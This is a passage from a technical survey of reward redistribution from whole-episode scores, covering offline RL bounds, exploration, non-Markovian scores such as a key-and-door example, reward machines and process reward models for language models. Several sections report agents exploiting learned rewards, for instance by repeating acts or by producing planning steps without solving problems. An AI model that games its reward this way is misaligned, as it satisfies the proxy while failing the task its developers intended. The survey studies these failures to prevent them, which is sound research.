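In *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a cautious method called PARTED. It uses least squares to split the scores into per-step rewards, then subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value. The penalty is larger where the recorded episodes give little information about the reward or what happens next. Xu and colleagues prove that if the rewards and the environment are linear in *d* features, the loss compared with the best policy shrinks at least as fast as *d*H³/√N, where H is the number of steps and N the number of recorded episodes.

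How well this works depends on coverage, which is usually measured by the *concentrability coefficient* C. For each action in each state at each step, the coefficient compares how often a new policy takes that action there with how often the recorded policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the recorded policy took an action 10% of the time in some state and the new policy always takes it, that action contributes a factor of 10. An action that never appears in the records makes C infinite.

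Although episode scores describe whole trajectories, requiring the records to cover whole trajectories would be hopeless. Suppose the recorded robot chose among five actions at random for 200 steps, and its actions did not affect its later states. A policy that follows one fixed sequence would produce that trajectory 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, times as often as the recorded policy, but it would take the chosen action at each step only five times as often.

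Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller number, C, is enough to bound the error. The average squared error in the predicted scores for the new policy is at most about H³C times the average squared error on the recorded episodes.

The proof uses an approximate version of the argument behind potential shaping. Suppose many recorded episodes pass through the same state. What happens afterwards does not depend on how the robot got there, so if the error accumulated before that state varied a lot between episodes, the later errors could not cancel it every time, and some of the recorded scores would fit badly. A good fit therefore means that the accumulated error is nearly the same each time the robot reaches that state. If the records cover each step of the new policy well, the accumulated error under that policy also stays close to the fixed value for each state until the end of the episode,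 where that value is near zero.

The recorded robot never rang the bell twice for the same parcel, so C is infinite for a robot that keeps ringing, and the example does not contradict the theorem. If the state had recorded neither the time nor whether the bell had already rung, a policy that depended only on the state could not have matched rings to parcels perfectly. Some shifts would have had extra rings, and their scores would have exposed the mistake.

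Jia and colleagues' simplest method fits one reward model and then uses it in an ordinary learning algorithm. Training might settle on any policy, so the recorded episodes have to cover all of them. A method that chooses a separate pessimistic reward for each policy needs them to cover only the best policy. This requirement is much weaker, but it is still not met if the recorded episodes omit something the best policy does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with five features in which a coverage coefficient of 10,000 makes the guarantee vacuous.

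Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how many episodes are needed when each has only one score. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits the rewards and the value function together. For each policy, it looks for a low estimate of the policy's value consistent with the recorded scores and transitions. It needs about H⁴C/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best expected score when each step's reward is between 0 and 1.

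The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on H⁴ in general, whereas the known lower limit with per-step rewards is H³. In the worst case, a 200-step task could need about 200 times as many episodes as it would with per-step rewards. The paper's hardest example has only two actions per step and no uncertainty about what happens next, so the extra episodes are needed entirely because the rewards are added into one number. The paper finds the same dependence on H for comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with larger constants.

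These guarantees require a reliable measure of uncertainty, which is difficult to get for a neural network. As a substitute, Tien and colleagues trained a second network to tell recorded behaviour from new behaviour, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour. None of the four penalty strengths they tried fixed the problem. The second network's output had become part of the reward, and the policy learned to exploit that too.

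### Exploring with fresh scores

An agent that can collect new scores can use its uncertainty to decide what to try next. Efroni and colleagues' first algorithm does this by choosing the policy with the highest plausible score. In the bell example, the agent would ring the bell 20 times, receive a score of 0 and update the model. The highest plausible score for ringing would then fall from 24.0 to about 1.0, while the honest shift's would stay at about 3.6, so the agent would go back to delivering parcels.

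*Cumulative regret* measures the total score the agent loses to such experiments over K episodes, compared with always using the best policy. If the agent already knows how the environment works, the regret is at most of order S·A·H·√K, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 times as many episodes, this limit grows only 10 times, so the limit on the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

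That algorithm is too slow to compute in practice. A faster one draws a reward at random from those still plausible and follows the best policy for it. The regret still grows with √K, even when the agent must also learn how the environment works, but the other factors are larger.

The bounds describe the worst case and can be very large. For a robot with 40 states, 5 actions and 200 steps, S·A·H is 40,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound would guarantee an average loss below 1 point only after 1.6 billion shifts. Still, the bound shows that exploration eventually corrects every mistake that matters, provided the score is a sum of per-step rewards.

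Counting states doesn't help when there are too many to list, so Chen and colleagues use *coverability*, which is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any set of records could achieve against every policy at once. It is a property of the environment, not of the data. For the 40-state robot it is at most 200, because records spread evenly over the 200 state-action pairs would cover each pair with probability 1/200. It can be small even when there are a huge number of states, if every policy visits similar ones.

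With scores between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs about C_cov·*d*·H³/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy, where C_cov is the coverability and *d* now measures the complexity of the reward and value models. It collects data by following its current policy and then switching to a fixed reference policy, once for each possible switching point. The resulting episodes begin similarly but end differently, which helps separate the contributions of different steps.

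### Why fitting the reward first can fail

The model's mistake about the bell was easy to correct because the model overvalued the bell, so training led the robot to it and exposed the mistake. If the model instead undervalues something the agent has never tried, the agent has no reason to try it.

Chen and colleagues constructed a small example with two steps. The first action makes no difference, and the second is a choice between A and B. The learner considers two possible rewards:

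| Reward | First step | A at second step | B at second step | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent has only ever chosen B, every score is 0.39 and both rewards fit perfectly. If the regression returns the false one, B looks better, so the agent keeps choosing B and may never discover that A scores 0.40.

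Retraining the reward model after every episode doesn't help, because each new episode fits the false reward as well as the old ones did. Optimism about values doesn't help either if it is applied after the reward has been fixed. In the example, the most optimistic value function the algorithm allows also leads to choosing B. The loss is only 0.01 points per episode, but no amount of further data removes it.

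Chen and colleagues' algorithm solves this by choosing the reward and the value function together. It selects the pair with the highest predicted total among those that fit the scores and are internally consistent. Once there is enough data to rule out inconsistent pairs, the predicted total is 0.40 under the true reward and 0.39 under the false one. The agent therefore tries A, and A's score of 0.40 rules out the false reward.

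This joint search is hard to compute in general. Chen and colleagues offer a simpler version for deterministic environments that needs no separate reward model. The reward for a step is the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state, so a single network can supply both values. The algorithm adds up these differences over the episode and fits the sum to the score.

Even the best exploration cannot always make up for missing per-step rewards. In Chen and colleagues' two-step task, the agent picks a direction in *d*-dimensional space, and one secret direction is best. The first reward rises as the choice gets closer to the secret direction, and the second falls by the same amount. An agent that sees both rewards can use them to find the secret direction. An agent that sees only the total gets an expected score of 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for the right one, so it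 has to try the directions one by one, and the number of directions grows exponentially with *d*.

This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result that episode scores are nearly as good as per-step rewards. Their theorem assumes that the records cover the relevant actions, and here that would require records of exponentially many directions. The coverability is exponentially large for the same reason. Per-step rewards avoid this problem by letting the agent work out the value of directions it has never tried.

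### Retraining in practice

Most systems just keep refitting the reward model as the policy produces new episodes, without using these algorithms. Evidence is mixed on how well this repairs a bad reward.

In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took 10 episodes from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old episodes, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted comparisons very accurately, and the policy still performed badly. They describe the experiment as preliminary and do not identify the cause. Their reward network had thousands of unknown numbers, whereas the bell example had only two, so correcting one mistake may still have allowed another.

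*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found more encouraging results with language models. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits quirks of the reward model, tended to shrink over successive rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the gains became smaller. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was reliable but limited how far training could improve it. Other ways of starting a round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Similarly, a robot that has learned to ring the bell may keep ringing it for some time after the reward for it has gone.

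A repaired reward may also work only for the policy that trained alongside it, like the imitation rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports the same failure for rewards learned from preferences, and recommends testing for it. One possible cause is a limited store of episodes. Once the robot stops ringing for no reason, new shifts gradually push the 20-ring shift out of the store. A reward of half a point per ring then fits the remaining scores as well as it did at the beginning, and a new robot trained on that reward would ring for no reason again. Keeping a few of the old failures in the store would prevent this.

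## Episode scores that are not a sum of per-step rewards

Fresh episodes could correct the delivery robot's reward for ringing the bell because a correct reward existed, which was 1 for a parcel and 0 for a ring. If the score is not a sum of per-step rewards, there may be no correct per-step reward, and in that case regression will produce a wrong one no matter how many episodes we use.

### The key and the door

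Suppose an agent explores a building where a chest stands behind a door. The agent scores 1 if it picks up the chest's key and opens the door, in either order, and 0 otherwise. It can do either without the other. The state records only the agent's position, not whether it has picked up the key or opened the door.

The records contain four kinds of episode in equal numbers: neither act, the key only, the door only, and both. If k is the reward for taking the key and d is the reward for opening the door, least squares minimises

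k² + d² + (k + d − 1)²

The three terms are the squared errors for the key alone, the door alone and both together. The minimum is at k = d = 1/3, which gives these predictions:

| Times agent takes key | Times agent opens door | Score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is not in the records. An agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up again gets a higher learned return than one that succeeds.

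The learned reward can mislead the agent even if the agent can do each act only once. Suppose it can either take the key for certain and stop, or try a risky route that achieves both acts 40% of the time and neither otherwise. The risky route has an average score of 0.4, but its expected learned reward is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. Taking only the key earns a learned reward of 1/3, so the agent chooses that, even though it always scores 0.

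The key-only episodes require k = 0, the door-only episodes require d = 0, and the successes require k + d = 1. No two numbers satisfy all three equations, so adding any number of episodes in the same proportions leaves the minimum at 1/3. Letting the model add a constant to every prediction makes the problem slightly worse, because the best rewards are then 1/2 each.

Adding episodes of the agent's own misbehaviour to the records doesn't solve the problem either. With one added episode of three pick-ups and a score of 0 for every four original episodes, k falls to about 0.05. But d rises to about 0.48, so the agent can earn more learned reward by repeatedly opening and closing the door than by succeeding. If an episode with three door openings and a score of 0 is added as well, both rewards fall to 1/12. Success is then worth 1/6, while doing either act three times is worth 1/4.

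No choice of k and d works. If neither reward is positive, success earns no more than doing nothing. Otherwise, let m be the larger reward. Success earns at most 2m, and the agent can earn exactly 2m by doing the act with the larger reward twice.

### Order, worst moments and final states

An episode's score can depend on the order of its steps as well as their combination. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet received it. A robot that brings coffee before the request may go through the same steps as one that brings it afterwards. If the state doesn't record past requests, any sum of per-step rewards gives both episodes the same total. Such rewards are *non-Markovian*, meaning they depend on the past in ways that the current state and action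 don't show.

A dispatcher might grade each shift by its longest delay. One 12-minute delay then scores worse than three 5-minute delays. But with a reward of −1 per minute of delay, the single delay scores better, because it totals −12 and the three shorter delays total −15. Some researchers similarly judge a language model's reasoning by its weakest step.

Human ratings of an episode may often not be a sum of per-step rewards. *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research showing that people give disproportionate weight to remarkable moments when they judge an experience. A rater who remembers one near-collision may give a low score to an otherwise excellent drive.

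Scores that depend only on the final state are easier to handle. Suppose the robot starts its shift away from the charger and scores 1 if it ends there. Rewards of 1 for moving onto the charger and −1 for leaving it add up to the right score, whatever the robot does in between. But as with the hidden switch, a method that favours even rewards may instead spread the reward over every step on the charger.

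### Which tasks a per-step reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks can be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no such reward can express.

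One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. A patrol robot, for instance, might pass two junctions and have to turn left at one and right at the other. It can make the turns in either order, but the state at the second junction does not record the first turn.

If the two correct patrols, left-then-right and right-then-left, are both optimal, they must have the same total reward, the maximum M. Their totals add up to 2M, and this sum includes the reward for each turn at each junction once. Left-then-left and right-then-right use the same four rewards, so their totals also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal it. Any reward that makes the two correct patrols optimal therefore makes the two wrong ones optimal too.

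Not every preference that a reward cannot express matters in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reviews an example in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can rank one policy above the other, but the two behave identically.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were impossible to express, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the theorem rests on counterexamples and does not give necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to be expressible.

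For any one finite environment, though, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and the task, so it cannot replace learning from scores. But a designer could run it on a small model of the task to check whether the state omits something important.

### Adding memory to the state

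The limits apply only if the definition of the state is fixed. In the example with the key, the designer can add a memory with four values: neither act done, only the key taken, only the door opened, or both done. If the step that changes the memory to "both done" earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0, the rewards add up to the correct score for every possible episode. Picking up the key again doesn't change the memory, so it earns no reward.

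The same method works for the longest delay. The memory holds the longest delay so far, and when a new delay is longer, the robot loses a point for each extra minute. With delays of 5, 10 and 7 minutes, the robot loses 5, 5 and 0 points, for a total of −10, which is the correct grade.

The four-valued memory only multiplies the number of states by four. In principle, the state could instead include the entire past, and the reward at the last step could be the whole score, but Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on the full history become very hard to learn as histories grow.

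The difficulty is finding a small memory that works. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) represents the memory as a *reward machine*, which has a finite number of memory values and rules for moving between them. Once the memory is part of the state, standard planning and reinforcement learning methods apply. The paper's algorithm identifies the machine by running experiments in the environment, and is guaranteed to learn the correct one under mild assumptions. A follow-up, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), lets the agent use the machine before it is complete.

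Gaon and Brafman combined two classic reinforcement learning algorithms with methods for learning such machines, and proved that some of the combinations eventually reach an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the approach to noisy rewards. A machine for the key example would remove the wrong incentive completely. But learning one from end-of-episode scores alone is harder than from rewards that arrive during the episode, because a late score does not show when the memory changed.

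*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) changes what the agent maximises instead of changing the state or the reward. For example, the agent can maximise the largest reward in an episode instead of the sum. The largest reward is the larger of the first reward and the maximum of the rest, so an algorithm can update it one step at a time, just as it would a sum. This method requires the designer to know how the score combines the steps and the agent to see a reward at every step, so it does not help when the only information is a single score.

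### Learning the memory from scores

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, train a neural network to learn the memory and the reward together. *Multiple-instance learning* is a branch of machine learning in which labels apply to whole groups of items. Here, each episode is a group of steps, and its label is the score:

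R_ep(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

The memory after step t is hₜ, and δ is the rule that updates it. An LSTM, the type of network RUDDER uses, learns δ, and the whole model minimises the squared error in the predicted scores. The score is still a sum of per-step rewards, but each reward can now depend on earlier steps.

One of their test tasks is close to the key example. An agent moves around a plane for 100 steps and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key. The state contains only its position. The table shows mean squared errors over ten runs:

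| Reward model | Error in episode score | Error in per-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, changes in predicted score | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, explicit step rewards | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, explicit step rewards and direct access to the current step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

Adding memory reduced the error in predicted episode scores by a factor of about 16 to 22. However, the model that predicted scores best was almost as inaccurate about the rewards for individual steps as the model without memory. The best predictor calculates each step's reward from the change in its predicted score, as RUDDER does, so some of that error may be harmless potential shaping.

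The choice of model mattered more in a lunar-landing task, where the craft had to spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off again and hover. Only the model with direct access to the current step produced agents that reliably learned to hover.

Early and colleagues give the learned memory to the agent as well as to the reward model. The agent needs it because an agent that can't tell whether it has the key doesn't know whether to look for it. Agents trained on the true reward without this memory performed poorly. On two of the five tasks, agents with the best learned model outperformed agents with the true reward and the true memory, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use.

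This approach can remove the wrong incentive in the key example, but it is not guaranteed to. None of the four kinds of recorded episode includes a second pick-up. An LSTM that has learned to remember the right information will give a second pick-up no reward, but another that fits the same scores might reward it as if it were new. Unlike plain regression, the LSTM can correct this mistake by training on an episode that exposes it, without introducing another.

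RUDDER's closing correction gives more protection, because it would bring the total for an episode without the door back to 0 even if the network wrongly raised its prediction with every pick-up. This works even though the score is not a sum of rewards for separate steps, but only if the agent's state includes enough memory and the agent does not discount rewards.

### Scoring parts of an episode

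Diaster, which Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, introduced, appears to relax the sum assumption. It cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, to score the parts so that

F(steps before the cut) + F(steps after the cut) ≈ R_ep(τ)

F can be any function of part of an episode, so it doesn't have to be a sum of per-step rewards. The reward for a step is the change in F when that step is added to the ones before it. A separate network without memory then learns to predict this change from only the current state and action, and the agent trains on the network's predictions.

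The key example is a problem at both stages. Suppose the cut falls between the key and the door. A first half with the key and a second half with the door must add up to 1. But either of those halves plus an uneventful one must add up to 0, and so must two uneventful halves. These conditions contradict one another, as those on k and d did. Diaster applies the sum assumption to the two halves instead of to single steps.

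Suppose the recurrent network did score every partial episode perfectly, giving 1 once the agent had done both acts and 0 until then. Suppose also that whenever the agent does both acts in the records, it takes the key first. Opening the door then raises F by 1 if the agent has the key and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The network without memory can't tell these cases apart, so it learns a reward of 1/2, their average, for opening the door and 0 for taking the key.

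The agent then has a reason to open the door but not to take the key. Opening the door three times without the key has a learned return of 1.5, although the score is 0.

Lin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards have the same average total as the scores under the policy that collected the data. This holds in the key example, where half the episodes include opening the door, which earns a learned reward of 1/2, so the average total is 1/4, the same as the average score. But the two averages differ once the policy changes. A second theorem is meant to show that the learned action values rank actions correctly, but its proof relies on the score being a sum of per-step rewards. In the key example, the learned value of taking the key is wrong, because opening the door earns 1/2 with or without the key.

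Diaster still performed well where the sum assumption holds. It learned faster than RUDDER, uniform redistribution and randomized return decomposition on most of seven simulated robot tasks. One or five cuts per episode worked best. When the researchers trained the agent directly on the changes in F, performance fell on all four tasks they tried. They attribute the drop to the fact that those rewards depend on the past, which the agent couldn't see. Giving the agent the recurrent network's memory might therefore have worked better than averaging over the past.

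### Uncertain rewards

Xiao and Jiao say their likelihood-based method accounts for dependence between steps, which earlier methods overlook. It treats each step's reward as drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the state and action. To train the reward for one step, it subtracts sampled rewards for all the other steps from the episode score, then adjusts that step's distribution to make the remainder more likely.

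In the key example, suppose the mean reward for opening the door is 1/3. The average remainder for the key is then 2/3 in successful episodes and 0 in episodes with the key alone. These average 1/3, which is again the least-squares answer, so three pick-ups are still worth 1 on average.

The paper's evidence of dependence is that rewards at neighbouring steps tend to be similar. This is different from the value of one step depending on whether another has happened. A running robot's next stride may resemble its last, yet the total can still be a simple sum. The designer could use the learned spread as a warning, since a wide curve for the key would mean that its apparent value varies from episode to episode. But the method treats this variation as noise, even though it depends entirely on the door.

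### Weighing steps by their context

Transformers can process many steps at once, so they can fit scores that depend on combinations of steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies one to tasks where each score covers a stretch of an episode, called a bag. The paper describes these scores as non-Markovian. But its theorem that the best policies stay the same assumes each score is the sum of rewards for single states and actions. No such rewards exist in the key example, so the theorem does not apply to it.

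Their later method, CoDeTr, drops this assumption. It predicts the score as a weighted sum:

R_ep(τ) ≈ Σₜ wₜ · rₜ

Each reward rₜ depends on the steps up to t, and each weight wₜ depends on the whole scored stretch. (The word "composite" in the method's name refers to complicated ways of combining rewards. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, use it for rewards that arrive in pieces but still add up.)

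Tang and colleagues tested CoDeTr on simulated robots with three kinds of score, each covering between 5 and 500 steps. CoDeTr generally beat the other methods. When the score depended mostly on the highest reward in the stretch, methods that assume an equally weighted sum did much worse. CoDeTr's weights in that case peaked at the steps with the highest true rewards. When the score was an ordinary sum, the weights stayed near 1 and CoDeTr performed about as well as the best alternatives.

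CoDeTr can fit all four kinds of episode in the key example, because the reward for opening the door can depend on an earlier pick-up. It is less clear whether it removes the wrong incentive. During policy training, the model receives only a fixed number of recent steps, which may not include the one where the agent took the key. It also lacks the rest of the episode, which the weights depended on when the model was fitted. The rewards the agent collects therefore may not add up to the predicted score, and the paper does not prove that they lead to the best policy.

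A transformer can also lose the order of steps. The default version of *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* treats an episode as an unordered collection of steps. It could learn that the key and the door matter together, but not that a request has to come before the coffee. For rewards that depend on the past, the paper's guide recommends turning on positional encoding, which gives the network each step's position in the episode.

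*Off policy RL with Delayed Rewards* (2022) defines action values over sequences of steps instead of single states, and does not learn a per-step reward. It proves that learning converges even when the delayed reward is non-Markovian. In CoDeTr's experiments, this approach worked with short delays but performed much worse as the delays grew.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The standard MuJoCo tests of reward redistribution cannot show the failure in the key example, because the episode score in those tests is the sum of the simulator's hidden per-step rewards.

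CoDeTr's tests are only a partial exception. One of the three scores adds up the squares of the hidden rewards, keeping their signs, so it is still a sum of per-step rewards. Another squares the total, again keeping its sign, so it ranks behaviour within any one stretch the same way the plain total does. Only the third, which is based on the highest reward, differs much from a sum, and a robot that runs well at every step still scores well on it. None of the three scores makes one action worthless unless another is also taken.

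A better test would use a task where the state does not show the link between two necessary actions and the agent can repeat either one. The key task of Early and colleagues comes closest, and their model without memory fitted the task's scores very badly. But they trained agents only on the true reward and on the models with memory, so the experiment does not show what an agent trained on the model without memory would have done.

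## Per-step rewards for language models trained on outcome scores

When a language model writes an answer, its state is the question plus everything it has written so far, so it doesn't have the memory problem of the agent with the key and the door. A per-step reward can therefore reproduce any score for a finished answer, usually in many ways. It is harder to split one score usefully over thousands of steps, and to stop the model from collecting step rewards without solving anything.

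Agents that use tools are a partial exception, because the text may not show everything that affects the outcome, such as the files on a remote server. Zhang gives an example in which the same text, actions and outcomes fit two different worlds, one where the action helps on average and one where it does harm. A method that uses only the logs can't distinguish between them.

### One score for thousands of tokens

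DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take 100 turns (each a full response, often with a tool call) and use several hundred thousand tokens. Often a program checks only the final result and gives it one score. Researchers want to divide the credit for that score among tokens, reasoning steps (such as the lines of a derivation) or turns.

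The usual baseline is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. (Some versions also divide by the standard deviation.) If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 2 of 8 are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

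A false start in a correct answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. These errors average out over enough answers, but that can take many attempts, as with the delivery robot's stop on the fourth floor.

### Redistributing the outcome score

One way to get rewards for individual tokens is to split up the outcome score. RED, a 2024 method, uses the internal activity of an existing reward model, which scores whole responses, to estimate how much each token contributed. T-REG, also from 2024, uses the language model's own probabilities, contrasting good answers with bad ones, so it needs no separate reward model.

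Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapted RUDDER to written reasoning. RREDCoT needs no separate network to predict the score, because it gets its predictions from the language model that wrote the answer:

1. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program cuts the reasoning at line breaks and similar marks. It then merges neighbouring pieces, starting where the model was least uncertain about what to write, until it has the desired number of segments.
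3. After each segment, the program measures how likely the model would be to give the correct answer if it stopped there. It also measures how likely the model would be to write out a reference solution from the training data.
4. The segment's raw weight is the combined change in these two probabilities.
5. The program rescales the weights and multiplies the answer's advantage by them.

If the third segment raises the chance of the correct answer from 10% to 60%, it gets a large share of the credit. The model only has to read existing text, which takes much less computation than writing new continuations from each point and counting how many succeed. Ielanskyi and colleagues needed 100 GPU-hours to sample such continuations for 30 questions with up to 40 segments each. RREDCoT still took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as training without redistribution.

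With a 4-billion-parameter model, RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of five tests. It scored 90.8% to GRPO's 85.0% on the 2024 AIME, but 58.3% to GRPO's 60.0% on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so each gap is less than two problems.

RUDDER guarantees that the best policies stay the same only if the weights add up to 1. In the main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues divided each weight by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which gives a total of 1 only if no weight is negative. For example, the absolute values of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 add up to 1, so the division leaves these weights unchanged, and their total is 0.6. In a second experiment, they used a formula that makes every weight positive and the total 1.

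The method also assumes that good reasoning leads towards the reference solution. It may score a valid proof by a different route as no progress, much as Align-RUDDER gave little reward to an agent that reached the treasure through the window. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could then be nonsensical, but they expect such cases to be rare in mathematics.

### Step rewards learned from outcome labels

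A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of an answer. Once trained, it can score a new answer even if nobody knows the correct result, which RREDCoT can't do.

Math-Shepherd, an early method, labels the steps of a solution automatically. From the end of each step, it has a language model write several continuations and counts how many reach the known answer. The step is labeled correct if enough of them do. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from the end of step 3 but only 1 of 8 from the end of step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. A process reward model then learns to predict these labels from the text.

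The labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, so the step counts as correct. A sound step early in a hard problem may count as wrong because the model can't finish the rest.

Knowing the final answer can also distort direct judgements of steps. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a verifier model judge each step 16 times and took the majority verdict. A reward model trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. A reward model trained on single judgements from a verifier that could see the correct answer scored 66.4. The researchers found that the verifier tended to approve flawed steps if the final answer was right and reject sound steps if the final answer was wrong.

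PRIME, which Cui and others introduced in 2025, trains a process reward model on outcome labels without labelling any steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, describe such rewards as implicit and compare them to direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models on people's choices. In that formulation, a token's reward depends on how much more likely the trained model makes it than a fixed reference model does:

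r(token) = β · log( probability under trained model / probability under reference model )

Here β sets the scale. The logarithms of the token ratios add up to the logarithm of their product, so the token rewards add up to β times the log ratio for the whole answer. If β is 1 and three tokens have ratios of 4, 1 and 0.5, their rewards are 1.39, 0 and −0.69. The total is 0.69, the logarithm of 2, so the whole answer is twice as likely under the trained model. Training can therefore fit the total to a label for the whole answer, and each token's reward can then be calculated from its ratio. This is return decomposition again, and the labels constrain only the totals.

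### Step rewards learned from human labels

People can label the steps directly. PRM800K, the most widely used dataset of this kind, contains roughly 800,000 human judgements of steps in solutions to about 12,000 mathematics problems.

Cheng and colleagues built their process reward model from a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score, then trained it on PRM800K to classify each solution step as correct or incorrect. During policy training, a program splits each new solution into steps. The reward model scores each step given the question and the earlier steps, and the program assigns that score to the step's last token. The problems used to train the policy don't need known answers.

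The model was very good at judging existing solutions. Cheng and colleagues used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers that another language model gave to each problem in MATH, a standard test set. This raised the share of correct answers from 42.4% to 62.6%. The model also set a record at the time for finding the first error on ProcessBench.

Human labels show which steps are correct, which outcome scores do not. But a correct step may contribute nothing to the solution, and the step scores need not add up to the outcome score. RUDDER's final correction would bring the total for an unsolved problem back to 0, however many acceptable steps the answer contained. Without that correction, a policy trained only on the step scores can be rewarded for acceptable steps even when it fails to solve the problem.

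### Adding up the step scores

Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to any step without an error, and the step rewards are summed. A correct five-step proof then gets 4, while twenty steps that only restate the problem and state a plan get 16.

Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice. In one of their examples, an answer had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, and some of the calculations were wrong. The planning steps had high scores, and the wrong calculations had negative scores. Adding up the scores made planning more likely and calculating less likely, so the model learned to think about problems without solving them.

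Training with the summed scores collapsed at the 25th update. After 80 updates, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Training still collapsed when a tenth of the problems also had a *verifiable reward*, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. This is not surprising, since that reward would raise the proof's total in the example above only from 4 to 5, still far below 16.

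Their remedy, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. This fits proofs better, because one wrong step can ruin the result however good the others are. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and every later step gets 0. Here is a four-step answer with a mistake at step 3:

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
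| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With the sum, each step's credit is its own score plus all the later ones, so even the wrong step gets positive credit. If the minimum is used instead, adding acceptable steps never increases the reward. PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

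The minimum kept training stable for at least 200 updates. The table shows the average accuracy on the five benchmarks for each model's best checkpoint:

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Verifiable rewards for all problems | 48.3% |
| Step rewards, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step rewards, minimum, plus verifiable rewards for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

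The last figure is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over verifiable rewards alone come from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0% and verifiable rewards alone averaged 45.3%. But the combination also beat verifiable rewards alone with two other starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

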